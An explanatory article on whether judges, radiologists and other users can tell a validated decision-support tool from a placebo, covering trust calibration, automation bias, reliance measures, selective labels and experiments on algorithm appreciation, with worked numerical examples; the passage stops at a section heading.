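# Can people tell a validated decision-support tool from a placebo? Trust calibration and automation bias in algorithmic advice

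## What it means to tell a validated tool from a placebo

A decision-support tool gives a person a score, prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Judges read risk scores before they set bail, radiologists look at marks that software has placed on a scan, and child-protection workers see a number beside a report of neglect. Few of them can test the tool they use. Most research on how people treat such advice is about trust calibration or automation bias. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a tool and the tool's actual quality. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself.

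A judge at a bail hearing might receive a file with the charge, the defendant's record and a line that reads "Risk of new arrest: 7 out of 10". That score could come from a statistical model that its developers fitted to thousands of old cases and then tested on later ones. It could also be a random whole number from 1 to 10, printed because a programming mistake has cut the model off from its data. The file would look the same either way, and the judge may have too few cases of her own to tell the difference.

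### Risk scores and validation

A risk score is a number that ranks cases by how likely a specific outcome is, such as a new arrest within two years, a missed court date, or a cancer diagnosis within twelve months. The score is not always a probability. On many ten-point scales, a 7 means only that the defendant ranks above at least 60% of a reference group. The chance of a new arrest at that rank could be 15% or 50%, depending on the group.

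A decision-support tool is validated if its outputs have predicted the outcome it is meant to predict on cases that were not used to build it. New cases matter because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data and look excellent on that data. A validation result holds for the outcome and population tested, so a study of adult defendants in one state is weak support for using the tool on teenagers in another.

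If the court releases 1,000 defendants and the police later rearrest 200 of them, the base rate (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) is 20%. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen rearrested defendant above a randomly chosen defendant who was not rearrested, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance, which is what the random generator achieves.

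Calibration is a separate property of a score and describes how closely its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Police go on to rearrest about 35 of every 100 defendants to whom a well-calibrated score assigns a 35% risk. (Trust calibration is unrelated and concerns the user's state of mind.) A program that prints "20%" for all 1,000 defendants is perfectly calibrated in this group but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every prediction of a good model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes it poorly calibrated.

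The share of correct predictions can't replace either figure. Here, a program that predicts a new arrest for a random tenth of defendants and none for the rest is right 74% of the time, because most people are not rearrested.

That program is a placebo tool, meaning that it looks like a real one but its outputs are statistically unrelated to the outcome. The word comes from drug trials, where some patients take a pill that matches the real one but lacks the active substance. A sham system is a placebo tool that researchers build for an experiment. Others arise by accident, as in the second courthouse.

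A tool that is no more accurate than chance is not necessarily a placebo, because its errors may follow a pattern, while a true placebo's do not. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) describes a model that is right on only 50% of yes-or-no questions, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation could reveal. Suppose a model is right for 80% of defendants under 25 and 20% of older defendants, and the two groups are the same size. A judge who knew this could follow the model for the younger defendants, do the opposite for the older ones, and be right 80% of the time.

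### Where the idea of calibrated trust came from

The vocabulary comes from research on pilots, ships' officers and plant operators who supervise automatic machinery. The standard reference, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), reviews that work alongside research on trust between people. It opens with cases of both too much trust and too little. Pilots failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

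Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may also have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway. Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how good a tool is, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance is what the person does with the tool's advice.

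Researchers commonly measure reliance in two ways. For yes-or-no decisions, they count how often people adopt the advice. For numerical estimates, they compute the weight of advice, which is the distance between a person's first and final estimates divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A caseworker who starts at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 60%, and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

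Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. They draw it as a diagonal on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on trust questionnaires, credits them with coining "trust calibration", but the idea is older. Lee and See cite Muir (1987) for it, as does *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving.

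*Resolution*, a less well-known term from the same review, is more relevant to the placebo problem. It describes how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. Someone who trusts every tool moderately will be well calibrated for a middling tool but will have no resolution. Lee and See also report that in several studies, some participants' trust changed substantially with the machine's capability, while other participants' trust changed relatively little.

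Mismatched trust can lead to over-reliance, which is following advice one should have rejected, or under-reliance, which is rejecting advice one should have followed. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. It produces errors of commission, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the software recommended it, and errors of omission, as when she misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and attributes them to people overlooking cues that would expose an error or believing the system to be better than their own judgement.

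### Three abilities that come apart

"Can people tell whether to trust the tool?" runs together three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

One is recognising that a whole tool is worthless. The judge in the second courthouse would do this if she concluded, from whatever evidence she had, that the numbers on her sheets are unrelated to what defendants later do. She could then stop reading them.

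Another skill is recognising when a good tool is wrong in a particular case. For example, a radiologist might overrule validated software because she sees that it has marked the shadow of a pacemaker wire as a lesion. To do this, she needs to know about the case rather than the tool's record. She could also reject a placebo's obviously wrong marks without suspecting that the marks she accepted were random too.

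Choosing how much to rely on a tool overall is also a separate task. People may know that a tool's answers are better than their own in most cases where the two differ, and still defer to it too rarely, or always defer even though some of their own answers were better.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest mathematical separation of the last two. Guo, Wu and colleagues define the reliance level as Pr(final answer = tool's answer | tool's answer ≠ person's own answer). They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and knows the relevant probabilities.

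In a made-up example, a radiologist and a validated tool disagree on 100 scans. Each scan poses a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right each time. The tool is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans and 15 of the 50 blurred ones. An ideal radiologist follows the tool on the sharp scans and keeps her own answer on the blurred ones, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 correct answers. A radiologist who always follows the tool gets 60. One who tosses a coin over each disagreement gets about 50, although he follows the tool about as often as the ideal radiologist does.

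Guo and colleagues would call the coin-tosser's shortfall pure *discrimination loss*, because he follows advice as often as he should but in the wrong cases. They would call the shortfall of the reader who always defers pure *reliance loss*, because nobody who follows the tool in all 100 cases could do better than 60. To compare losses across experiments, they divide each loss by the gain that the ideal combination of person and tool offers over the better of the two alone, which here is 80 − 60 = 20.

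That scale can be undefined for a placebo. If the tool's output is noise, and the reader's own answer is more likely right than wrong on every scan, the best policy is to ignore the tool, so the combination gains nothing over the reader alone and the divisor is zero. The framework was made to measure how well people use useful advice, and whether the tool is a placebo has to be settled first.

### How current studies measure appropriate reliance

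Raees and Papangelis searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and found 22 studies that measure appropriate reliance by what people do. In 20 of them, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then may revise their answer. Ten studies judge reliance by the final decision, which the review calls the traditional view. Following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice count as appropriate, and anything else is over- or under-reliance. Two studies use a "dominance" view and judge reliance by whether the technology's influence on a decision helps or harms.

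Suppose someone answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly without looking at the tool, a placebo that answers at random. His answer matches the tool's 70% of the time when the tool is right and differs from it 70% of the time when the tool is wrong. Under the traditional view, he has followed most of the correct advice and rejected most of the wrong advice, even though he saw none of it. The survey *Explain To Decide* (2023) raises the general objection that such percentages cannot separate correct discrimination from a mere overlap between the person's decisions and the machine's.

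The remaining ten studies use a pair of measures meant to fix this:

- *Relative AI reliance* takes the cases in which the person began wrong and the tool was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the tool's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* takes the cases in which the person began right and the tool was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

The man who ignores the coin now scores 0% and 100%, which describes him far more accurately. Whether the 0% is a fault depends on the tool. He can do no better with a coin, because its advice carries no information about which of his answers to change. But if he ignored a validated tool that is right more often than he is, the same 0% would be a serious mistake.

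*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also measures how often people agree with the tool overall and how often they switch to its answer after initially disagreeing. It restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement, because agreement from the start is not clear evidence of reliance. That restriction matters even more when comparing two tools. Suppose the same man, who is right 70% of the time, ignores both a coin and a validated tool that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of his own. He will agree with the validated tool on 62% of questions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and with the coin on 50%. Anyone who looked only at raw agreement would mistake that 12-point gap for an ability to tell the two apart.

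### Why high reliance alone proves little

All of these measures describe how a person handles advice from one tool. Testing whether the person would have treated a worse tool differently requires two tools. The table uses invented numbers, and each percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the tool's answer.

| | Follows the validated tool | Follows the placebo tool | Difference |
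|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| User B | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

Only User B tells the tools apart. In an experiment with only the validated tool, B would look more deferential than A, which might raise a worry about automation bias. Averaging over both tools would also hide the difference, since A's average is 60% and B's is 55%. An experiment with only the placebo would show that A follows worthless advice 60% of the time. That certainly harms A, but the experiment wouldn't show whether A would have followed good advice 60% of the time or 95%.

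User B's reliance is also poorly calibrated. If B's own judgement beats chance on every case, B should not rely on the placebo at all, but B still follows it far too often. B detects a difference between the validated tool and the placebo without fully acting on it.

There is a little evidence that people with a trusting disposition need not be poor at discrimination. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the comparison group. This result comes from only one condition of one study, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if high trust were the problem.

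### The comparison an ideal study needs

The ideal study gives the same users an informative tool and an uninformative one through the same interface, without telling them which is which. This design applies the definition of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, who consider trust warranted when the tool's trustworthiness causes it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the usual test in the same terms, with researchers manipulating a tool's trustworthiness and measuring users' reliance on it.

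The design of the placebo matters. A tool that gives a 10 to a first offender charged with shoplifting would be easy to spot, and spotting it would show only that the user knows about shoplifters. One solution is to shuffle the validated tool's scores among the cases, so that the placebo produces each score exactly as often as the real tool does. Some scores will still be absurd, so User B's pattern could arise from rejecting bad advice case by case, without any suspicion of the tool as a whole. Shuffling also provides a way to check this, because if the ten scores are equally common, about one case in ten keeps its original score by chance. On those cases, users of both tools see identical sheets, so if they give the score different weight, the difference must come from what they have come to believe about the tool.

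Users should record their own answer before they see the advice, and researchers should randomize the order of the two tools, since a bad first tool may make people distrust the next one. Researchers also have to decide whether users get outcome feedback, which means finding out after a decision what the correct answer or actual outcome was. Such feedback lets users check the advice, a chance that many judges and caseworkers never get. The study should also report the gap in quality between the tools, because failing to tell an AUC of 0.55 from 0.5 is a much smaller failure than failing to tell 0.85 from 0.5.

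Finally, there has to be an outcome to check the tool against. Benk and Sokol object that trust calibration presupposes an "oracle" who knows which outputs are correct, and that no such knowledge exists for many real decisions. The objection has little force for missed court dates, because court records show whether the person appeared. It has more force when the question is whether a child is safe at home. Researchers then have to use something they can count, such as a later removal by the authorities, and a tool that predicts removals well may still predict safety poorly.

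## Theory: what a user can learn from their own cases

A judge has one tool and her own caseload, with no second tool to compare and no researcher to shuffle the scores, so she can learn how good the tool is only by watching it. It is easiest to work out how long that takes if we assume that each case poses a yes-or-no question, "yes" is the right answer half the time, the judge always finds out the right answer later, and her decision doesn't affect it. These conditions are more favorable than any court offers.

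### Counting correct answers

Suppose a validated tool is right in 65% of cases and a placebo in 50%. The judge keeps a tally and settles in advance how many correct answers will convince her. She wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a placebo and about an 80% chance of accepting the validated tool. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, and on the normal curve the two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations. The number of cases she needs is

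n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)]²

The square roots measure how widely single results scatter under each tool, and the divisor is the difference she is trying to detect. The numerator is 0.822 + 0.402 = 1.224. Dividing by 0.15 gives 8.16, which squared is 66.6, so she needs 67 cases. She would accept the tool if it gets at least 41 right. A placebo meets that threshold about 4% of the time, and the validated tool meets it 78% of the time.

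Few people would wait that long. After 20 cases the validated tool will have about 13 right answers, but a placebo gets 13 or more right 13% of the time. Statistical training is weak protection against judging from too few cases. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recall a 1969 experiment in which methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, estimated by intuition how many cases various studies would need. Their estimates were poor, although they knew how to compute the answer.

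### Watching for agreement

Many users never learn the outcome. They can still compare the tool's answers with their own, reasoning that a good tool should agree with a competent person more often than a random tool does.

Let the user's accuracy be h and the tool's accuracy a, and suppose that their errors are independent given the outcome, so that a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other is mistaken too. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability h × a, and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − h) × (1 − a). The sum can be rearranged as

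agreement = 0.5 + 2(h − 0.5)(a − 0.5)

If the judge and the tool are both right 65% of the time, they agree in 54.5% of cases. A placebo has an accuracy of 0.5, which makes the second term zero, so it agrees with her 50% of the time however accurate she is. She now has to detect a gap of 4.5 percentage points instead of 15, and the same test requires about 760 cases. At ten cases a week, the tally of agreements would take her a year and a half, compared with seven weeks for the tally with outcomes.

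| Tool's accuracy | Cases needed with outcomes | Agreement with a user who is right 65% of the time | Cases needed without outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 51.5% | 6,900 |
| 65% | 67 | 54.5% | 760 |
| 80% | 15 | 59% | 190 |
| 95% | 5 | 63.5% | 83 |

The agreement formula is symmetric between user and tool, so the last two columns also describe a tool of 65% accuracy judged by users who are right 55%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the time. A user who never errs would need only 67 cases, because her own answers are as good as the outcomes, but she has no use for the tool. Someone who is guessing learns nothing from agreement, so the people who could gain most from good advice are the least able to test it this way.

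A user can do somewhat better by judging the tool only on cases she finds obvious. Suppose one case in five is obvious to her, and on those she is right 95% of the time while the tool is still right 65% of the time. She then needs 83 obvious cases, or about 415 cases in all.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the tool's, and this assumption can easily fail. A worthless tool might flag every defendant with a visible tattoo, where half of the defendants have one and tattoos have no relation to missed court dates. The judge is also wary of tattoos. She is right in 85% of the cases where the tool is right and 45% of the cases where it is wrong, for an overall accuracy of 65%. She agrees with this tool 70% of the time, far more often than with the tool in the table that is actually 65% accurate. Because the tool reproduces her prejudice, it appears to her to have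 good judgement.

Agreement can also make a validated tool look like a placebo. Suppose the tool is right in 65 cases out of 100, and the judge is right in 40 of those 65 and in 25 of the other 35. Both are 65% accurate, but they agree in only 50 cases, the same as if the tool were a placebo. The tool could still be worth having, because it is right in 25 of the 35 cases she gets wrong.

All of these figures leave out what the judge believed beforehand. Someone whose employer has installed a tool will probably presume that it works. Suppose she starts at odds of 19 to 1 that the tool is the validated one, but it is a placebo. By Bayes' rule, each correct answer multiplies those odds by 1.3 (0.65 ÷ 0.5) and each wrong one by 0.7. On a typical run, she needs about 62 cases with known outcomes just to reach even odds, or about 720 cases if she has only agreement to go by.

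### How a base rate flatters a placebo

Outcomes are rarely balanced, and this raises a placebo's accuracy, as it did for the program that predicted new arrests at random. If 15% of defendants would miss court, a placebo that flags a random 15% of them is right in 74.5% of cases (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). A program that flags nobody is right in 85%.

The same arithmetic inflates agreement. If the judge suspects 15% of defendants and the placebo flags an unrelated 15%, her suspicions and its flags agree in 74.5% of cases, so she may well feel that its assessments resemble her own.

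A validated tool, by contrast, might flag 150 of 1,000 defendants, 45 of whom would miss court. That is a rate of 30%, twice the base rate of 15%, which is useful to know, but the tool's overall accuracy is only 79%. Distinguishing that from the placebo's 74.5% takes about 550 cases with outcomes. The judge needs fewer cases if she counts only flagged defendants and checks whether 15% or 30% of them miss court. That takes about 42 flagged defendants, or about 280 cases in all.

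To use this shortcut, she has to know the base rate and take it into account. People often fail to take it into account even when told the number, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. If a disease affects 15% of people and a test is right 80% of the time, a positive result means a 41% chance of disease, but many people give an answer much closer to 80%. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) found that people learned slowly and only partially over 200 rounds of feedback on a problem of this type.

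### Outcomes that the decision hides

So far the judge has seen every outcome, but in a bail court she sees only whether the defendants she releases return. Suppose again that 15% of defendants would miss court if released, and that a placebo gives each of 1,000 defendants a random score from 1 to 10. The judge releases everyone with a score of 6 or less. Of the 600 she releases, 510 return, so she sees an 85% success rate among those the tool scored as low risk.

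She detains the other 400, and 340 of them would also have come back. That is 85% again, but no record of it exists, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. She would need both rates to discover that the tool is a placebo, and she has only the one for released defendants. If a validated tool had raised the success rate among released defendants to 92%, she could not have known that this was better without knowing what rate to expect from releasing people at random.

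Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The "labels" are outcomes, and they are selective because earlier human decisions determine which ones we observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge sets bail, whether an outcome appears in the data can depend on whether the defendant pays as well as on the judge's opinion.

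Outcomes are missing for only one kind of disagreement between the user and the tool. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes his work for a company that wanted software to help with small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant and the software predicted default, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower had repaid. But when the officer had refused an applicant the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Such records can show that a tool would have avoided some bad loans, but not whether the extra applicants it would have accepted were good risks.

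A judge could try to fill the gap by looking at the high-scored defendants she released anyway. But they aren't typical of high-scored defendants, because something reassured her about them, perhaps a parent in the courtroom or a new job that the score left out. If her reasons were good, many of these defendants will return to court, and a validated tool will seem to raise false alarms.

Researchers have tried to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one method, which assumes that a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject cases like it. If they all consulted the same placebo, its random numbers would lead them to reject the same people, and the filled-in outcomes would wrongly make those numbers look predictive. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*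 (2026) objects more broadly that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Users rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, but an accident sometimes reveals it. *Belief in the unstructured interview* recounts a case from 1979, when a new law required a Texas medical school to take 50 more students near the end of its admissions round. The school had already rejected these students, largely on impressions from interviews. At the end of medical training and one further year, they and the students the school had initially chosen showed no meaningful differences in dropout, academic and clinical performance, or honours. Without the law, the interviewers would have had no rejected students to compare. Fifty students are still too few to rule out a modest difference. Telling a dropout rate of 15% from one of 5%, for instance,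 takes about 110 people in each group.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Sometimes a decision causes the outcome that the tool predicted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) mentions doctors who predict whether a comatose patient will recover when they decide whether to extend life support. If a tool predicts that a patient is unlikely to recover, and the patient dies after the doctors withdraw support, the prediction will look correct whatever the patient's real chances were.

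Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling those patients' tongues. Because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his hunches come true.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) describes a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can predict who will tip well and gives those customers better service. Suppose he gets his predictions from a placebo app that marks half of his tables at random, and that 70% of customers tip well after good service and 40% after poor service. Then 70% of customers at marked tables tip well and 60% at unmarked tables do not, so the app appears to be right 65% of the time, the same accuracy as the validated tool in the earlier calculation. As long as the waiter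 keeps serving people as the app suggests, more cases will not show him that it is a placebo and will only make him more confident in it.

Einhorn and Hogarth point out that the waiter could run an experiment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. With the app, he would find that tips depend on the service, not on the app's marks. But he would lose income if his predictions were good, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this problem will always choose to learn. To run the same experiment, a judge would have to detain people she believes are safe.

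The same effect can make a useful tool look useless. Suppose it correctly identifies defendants with a 40% chance of missing court, compared with 10% for the rest. The court sends the high-risk group reminders and arranges lifts, and their rate falls to 10%. Both groups now miss court equally often, and a clerk who looks only at the results will conclude that the scores have no predictive value.

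### Why confidence persists without validity

In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) published a model built mainly from hidden outcomes, base rates and decisions that affect their own outcomes. They wanted to explain a contradiction in the research of their time, which had found that experts often judge badly but are still very confident. The model covers tasks in which someone makes a judgement, acts on it, and later uses the outcome to assess how good the judgement was. It generates outcomes from the validity of the judgement, the base rate, the share of cases the person accepts, and any effect of the action itself. In the model, people could develop and keep high confidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

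In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a placebo test to pick 20 people from 100 applicants. Sixty of the 100 could do the job unaided, and the firm's training raises the success rate of those it hires to 80%. She ends up with 16 good employees and 4 bad ones, which feels like strong support for the test even though it contributed nothing. With the same training, 64 of the 80 people she turned away would also have done well, but she never finds that out.

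Memory makes this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that people find it easier to remember how often something happened than how often it happened out of all the times it could have. The employer can easily recall her 16 successes, but to judge her success rate she must also remember the failures, and to make a fair comparison she must consider the people she rejected. Einhorn and Hogarth link this to a general reluctance to look for evidence against one's beliefs, which most attempts at training had failed to change.

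The model concerns a person's own judgement, but the argument also applies to a tool, because the user of a score sees outcomes through the same filter. The user of a score does have one advantage, since a score is written down and someone else can later check it against what happened, whereas a hunch usually goes unrecorded.

Organisations can fool themselves in a similar way. In their 1981 review, Einhorn and Hogarth complain that many applications of decision aids are single cases with no comparison group, which they consider scientifically useless for showing that the aid works. They add that clients tend to seek help when things are going badly. If a court buys a tool after an unusually bad year for missed appearances, the next year will probably be better even if the tool is a placebo, because more ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones.

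People can stay confident in their judgments even after seeing accurate statistics that show those judgments are poor. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school reported that the assessments had predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he could tell how each new candidate would do. This is one man's recollection, but he had the feedback that most users of risk scores lack.

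### When experience teaches

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. They agreed that skill develops under two conditions: the environment contains cues with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person gets enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under such specifiable conditions.

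These conditions separate professions fairly well. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. The lists describe how well people do their own work, and judging a tool is a different task. Someone who reads scans expertly may have had little practice at it.

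Kahneman and Klein write that people will find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback that isn't misleading. By this reasoning, users should soon recognize a tool that is right 95% of the time, and the table above shows that five cases are enough. Weak tools are harder to recognize, but they can be worth using. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly beat people under two conditions, one of which is that the available cues are so weak that people overlook them or apply them inconsistently. A score combines several such cues into one number, which makes the pattern easier to see than any single cue. At 55% accuracy, though, a user still needs about 620 cases with outcomes to distinguish the score from noise.

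A user's feeling of certainty doesn't help settle the matter either. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an intuition is valid, partly because it reflects how coherent the available information is, not how good it is. A risk score that fits the charge and the defendant's manner may feel convincing for that reason alone. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms, but they note that operators tend to become passive once an algorithm is in charge, and a passive user is unlikely to make 760 careful comparisons.

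### Settings that escape these limits

Weather forecasts avoid almost every problem described so far. Users learn the outcome of every forecast within a day, and acting on the forecast doesn't change the weather. In a place where it rains on half of all days, anyone who kept a tally could tell a forecast that is right 65% of the time from a coin toss in about ten weeks. Rare events are still harder, and Kahneman and Klein note that professional forecasters predict ordinary rain and temperature better than hail.

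Users can check some tools directly. A driver finds out within minutes whether the road on the map exists. A user who enters the same file twice and gets a 3 and then an 8 can tell that the scores are random without waiting for any outcome. But getting the same score twice is little evidence that a tool is not a placebo, because a placebo could store its random scores or compute them from the case number.

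Organisations can pool cases. Twenty judges with 40 cases each have 800 between them, and a research office can compare old scores with court records, as in ordinary external validation. When outcomes are known only for some defendants, pooling also permits a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. It requires courts to assign cases more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 (15%) miss court, and a strict judge releases 800. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900, remove the 100 with the highest scores, and compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's. Removing people by a placebo's score leaves the failure rate at about 15%, while a validated score should lower it. A judge cannot do this from memory, because it requires other judges' records and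 a reason to think their defendants are similar.

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials in which people make some decisions with a tool's advice and others without it. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants and judges release 700 in each. With advice, 630 of those released come back to court, and without it 600 do. Random assignment means both groups started with about the same number of people who would come back if released, so the judges with advice must have detained about 30 fewer of them. Researchers can work this out without seeing what any detained person would have done, but they have to assume that the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

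Such a trial tests the judge and the tool together. If advice makes no difference, the tool may be a placebo, or the judges may have ignored a good tool. D'Amour shows that the data give only an upper and a lower limit on the tool's performance by itself. The uncertainty comes from defendants whom the judges detained and the tool would have released.

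## Experiments on first beliefs about a tool

A judge who needs 67 cases with known outcomes to recognise a placebo must decide how far to trust the tool on some other basis until then. She can go by its name, perhaps who built it, her opinion of computers in general, and whether the advice seems sensible given her own view of the case. Psychologists and economists have measured how much such things influence people, usually by giving everyone the same advice and changing only what they read about its source.

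### The judge-advisor task

Most of these experiments use the procedure described earlier, in which people answer, see advice and may then revise their answer. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor task and credit it to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The "judge" is the person who makes the decision. Researchers often reward accurate final answers, so participants have a reason to use good advice and ignore bad advice.

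The usual measure is again the weight of advice, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it. Someone who moves their estimate 9 pounds towards advice that was 20 pounds away has a weight of 0.45. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Whether people give advice too much or too little weight depends on how good the advice is. If the advice is the guess of one randomly chosen stranger, it is generally best to average it with one's own guess, which means a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 0.30 to 0.35 of the way toward the advice. The best weight for a placebo is ordinarily 0, so the same habit of discounting advice that reduces accuracy with a good adviser improves it with a worthless one.

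### The same advice under different labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then read the same advice, 163 pounds. This was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound too low. Some read that an algorithm had computed the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was those participants' average guess. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one.

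The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues named the effect algorithm appreciation. A group of 119 researchers who saw the materials for the attraction experiment predicted the opposite on average, that people would give the human advice more weight.

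Some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. In another experiment, participants had to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus before seeing any estimates. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

In these experiments the advice was identical, so the label carried no information about quality. Logg and colleagues also ran a version in which the description did indicate quality. They told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. They put the ideal weight on the advice at 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm, but participants gave it 0.24 and 0.34. This real, stated difference in quality shifted reliance by 0.10, while changing only the wording had shifted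 it by 0.15 in the first experiment. The two experiments had different participants, and the small gap between 0.10 and 0.15 means little, but a large stated difference in quality evidently had no larger effect than the word "algorithm" alone.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 experienced forecasters who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public on the photograph and three forecasts, one about electric-car sales and two about international politics. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and among people who received "algorithmic" advice, they were less accurate than the public. The accuracy result rests on three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the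 deadline. The professionals' habit of discounting advice would have protected them from a placebo, but it would also have led them to ignore a validated tool.

The difficulty of a question also affects reliance. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, had people count the crowd in a photograph. The advice was the true number, and participants read that it came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. Participants in the second experiment each saw both labels and showed no reliable preference on easy pictures, but preferred the algorithm on hard ones. This pattern makes a placebo harder to catch, because people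 rely on the label most when they are least able to recognize bad advice from their own answers.

Bogert and colleagues also found that participants who kept receiving advice under the algorithm label became more confident in their own first guesses on later pictures and spent slightly less time on them, although the two groups had started out alike. If users of real tools do the same, they will put less effort into the first answers they need for checking the tool.

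People do not always prefer algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) showed 349 people in the UK five answers to economics questions, three correct and two wrong, and paid them for each answer they judged correctly. Some were told that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some were told nothing about the source. Participants accepted about as many answers attributed to chatbots as to economists, whether the question had a clear mathematical answer or called for more judgement.

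This result does not rule out a modest effect of the label. Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they rejected from the number they accepted, and decided in advance to treat any difference below 1.5 points on the mathematical questions as negligible. Changing one verdict shifts the score by two points, so the label could have altered three verdicts in every twenty and still been counted as negligible. For the other questions, Antoniou found no significant difference but did not test whether the two sources were equivalent. The task also differs from the others because participants judged someone else's answer without first giving their own, and could read the question and all the options, so they had less need of the label.

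A person who knows only that advice comes from an algorithm has some reason to give it extra weight. Bogert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were, on average, 10% more accurate than human judgement. But that average covers only algorithms that researchers had thought worth testing. A placebo labelled as an algorithm gets the same extra weight, and a person who sees only the label can't tell it from a validated tool.

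### What happens after a visible mistake

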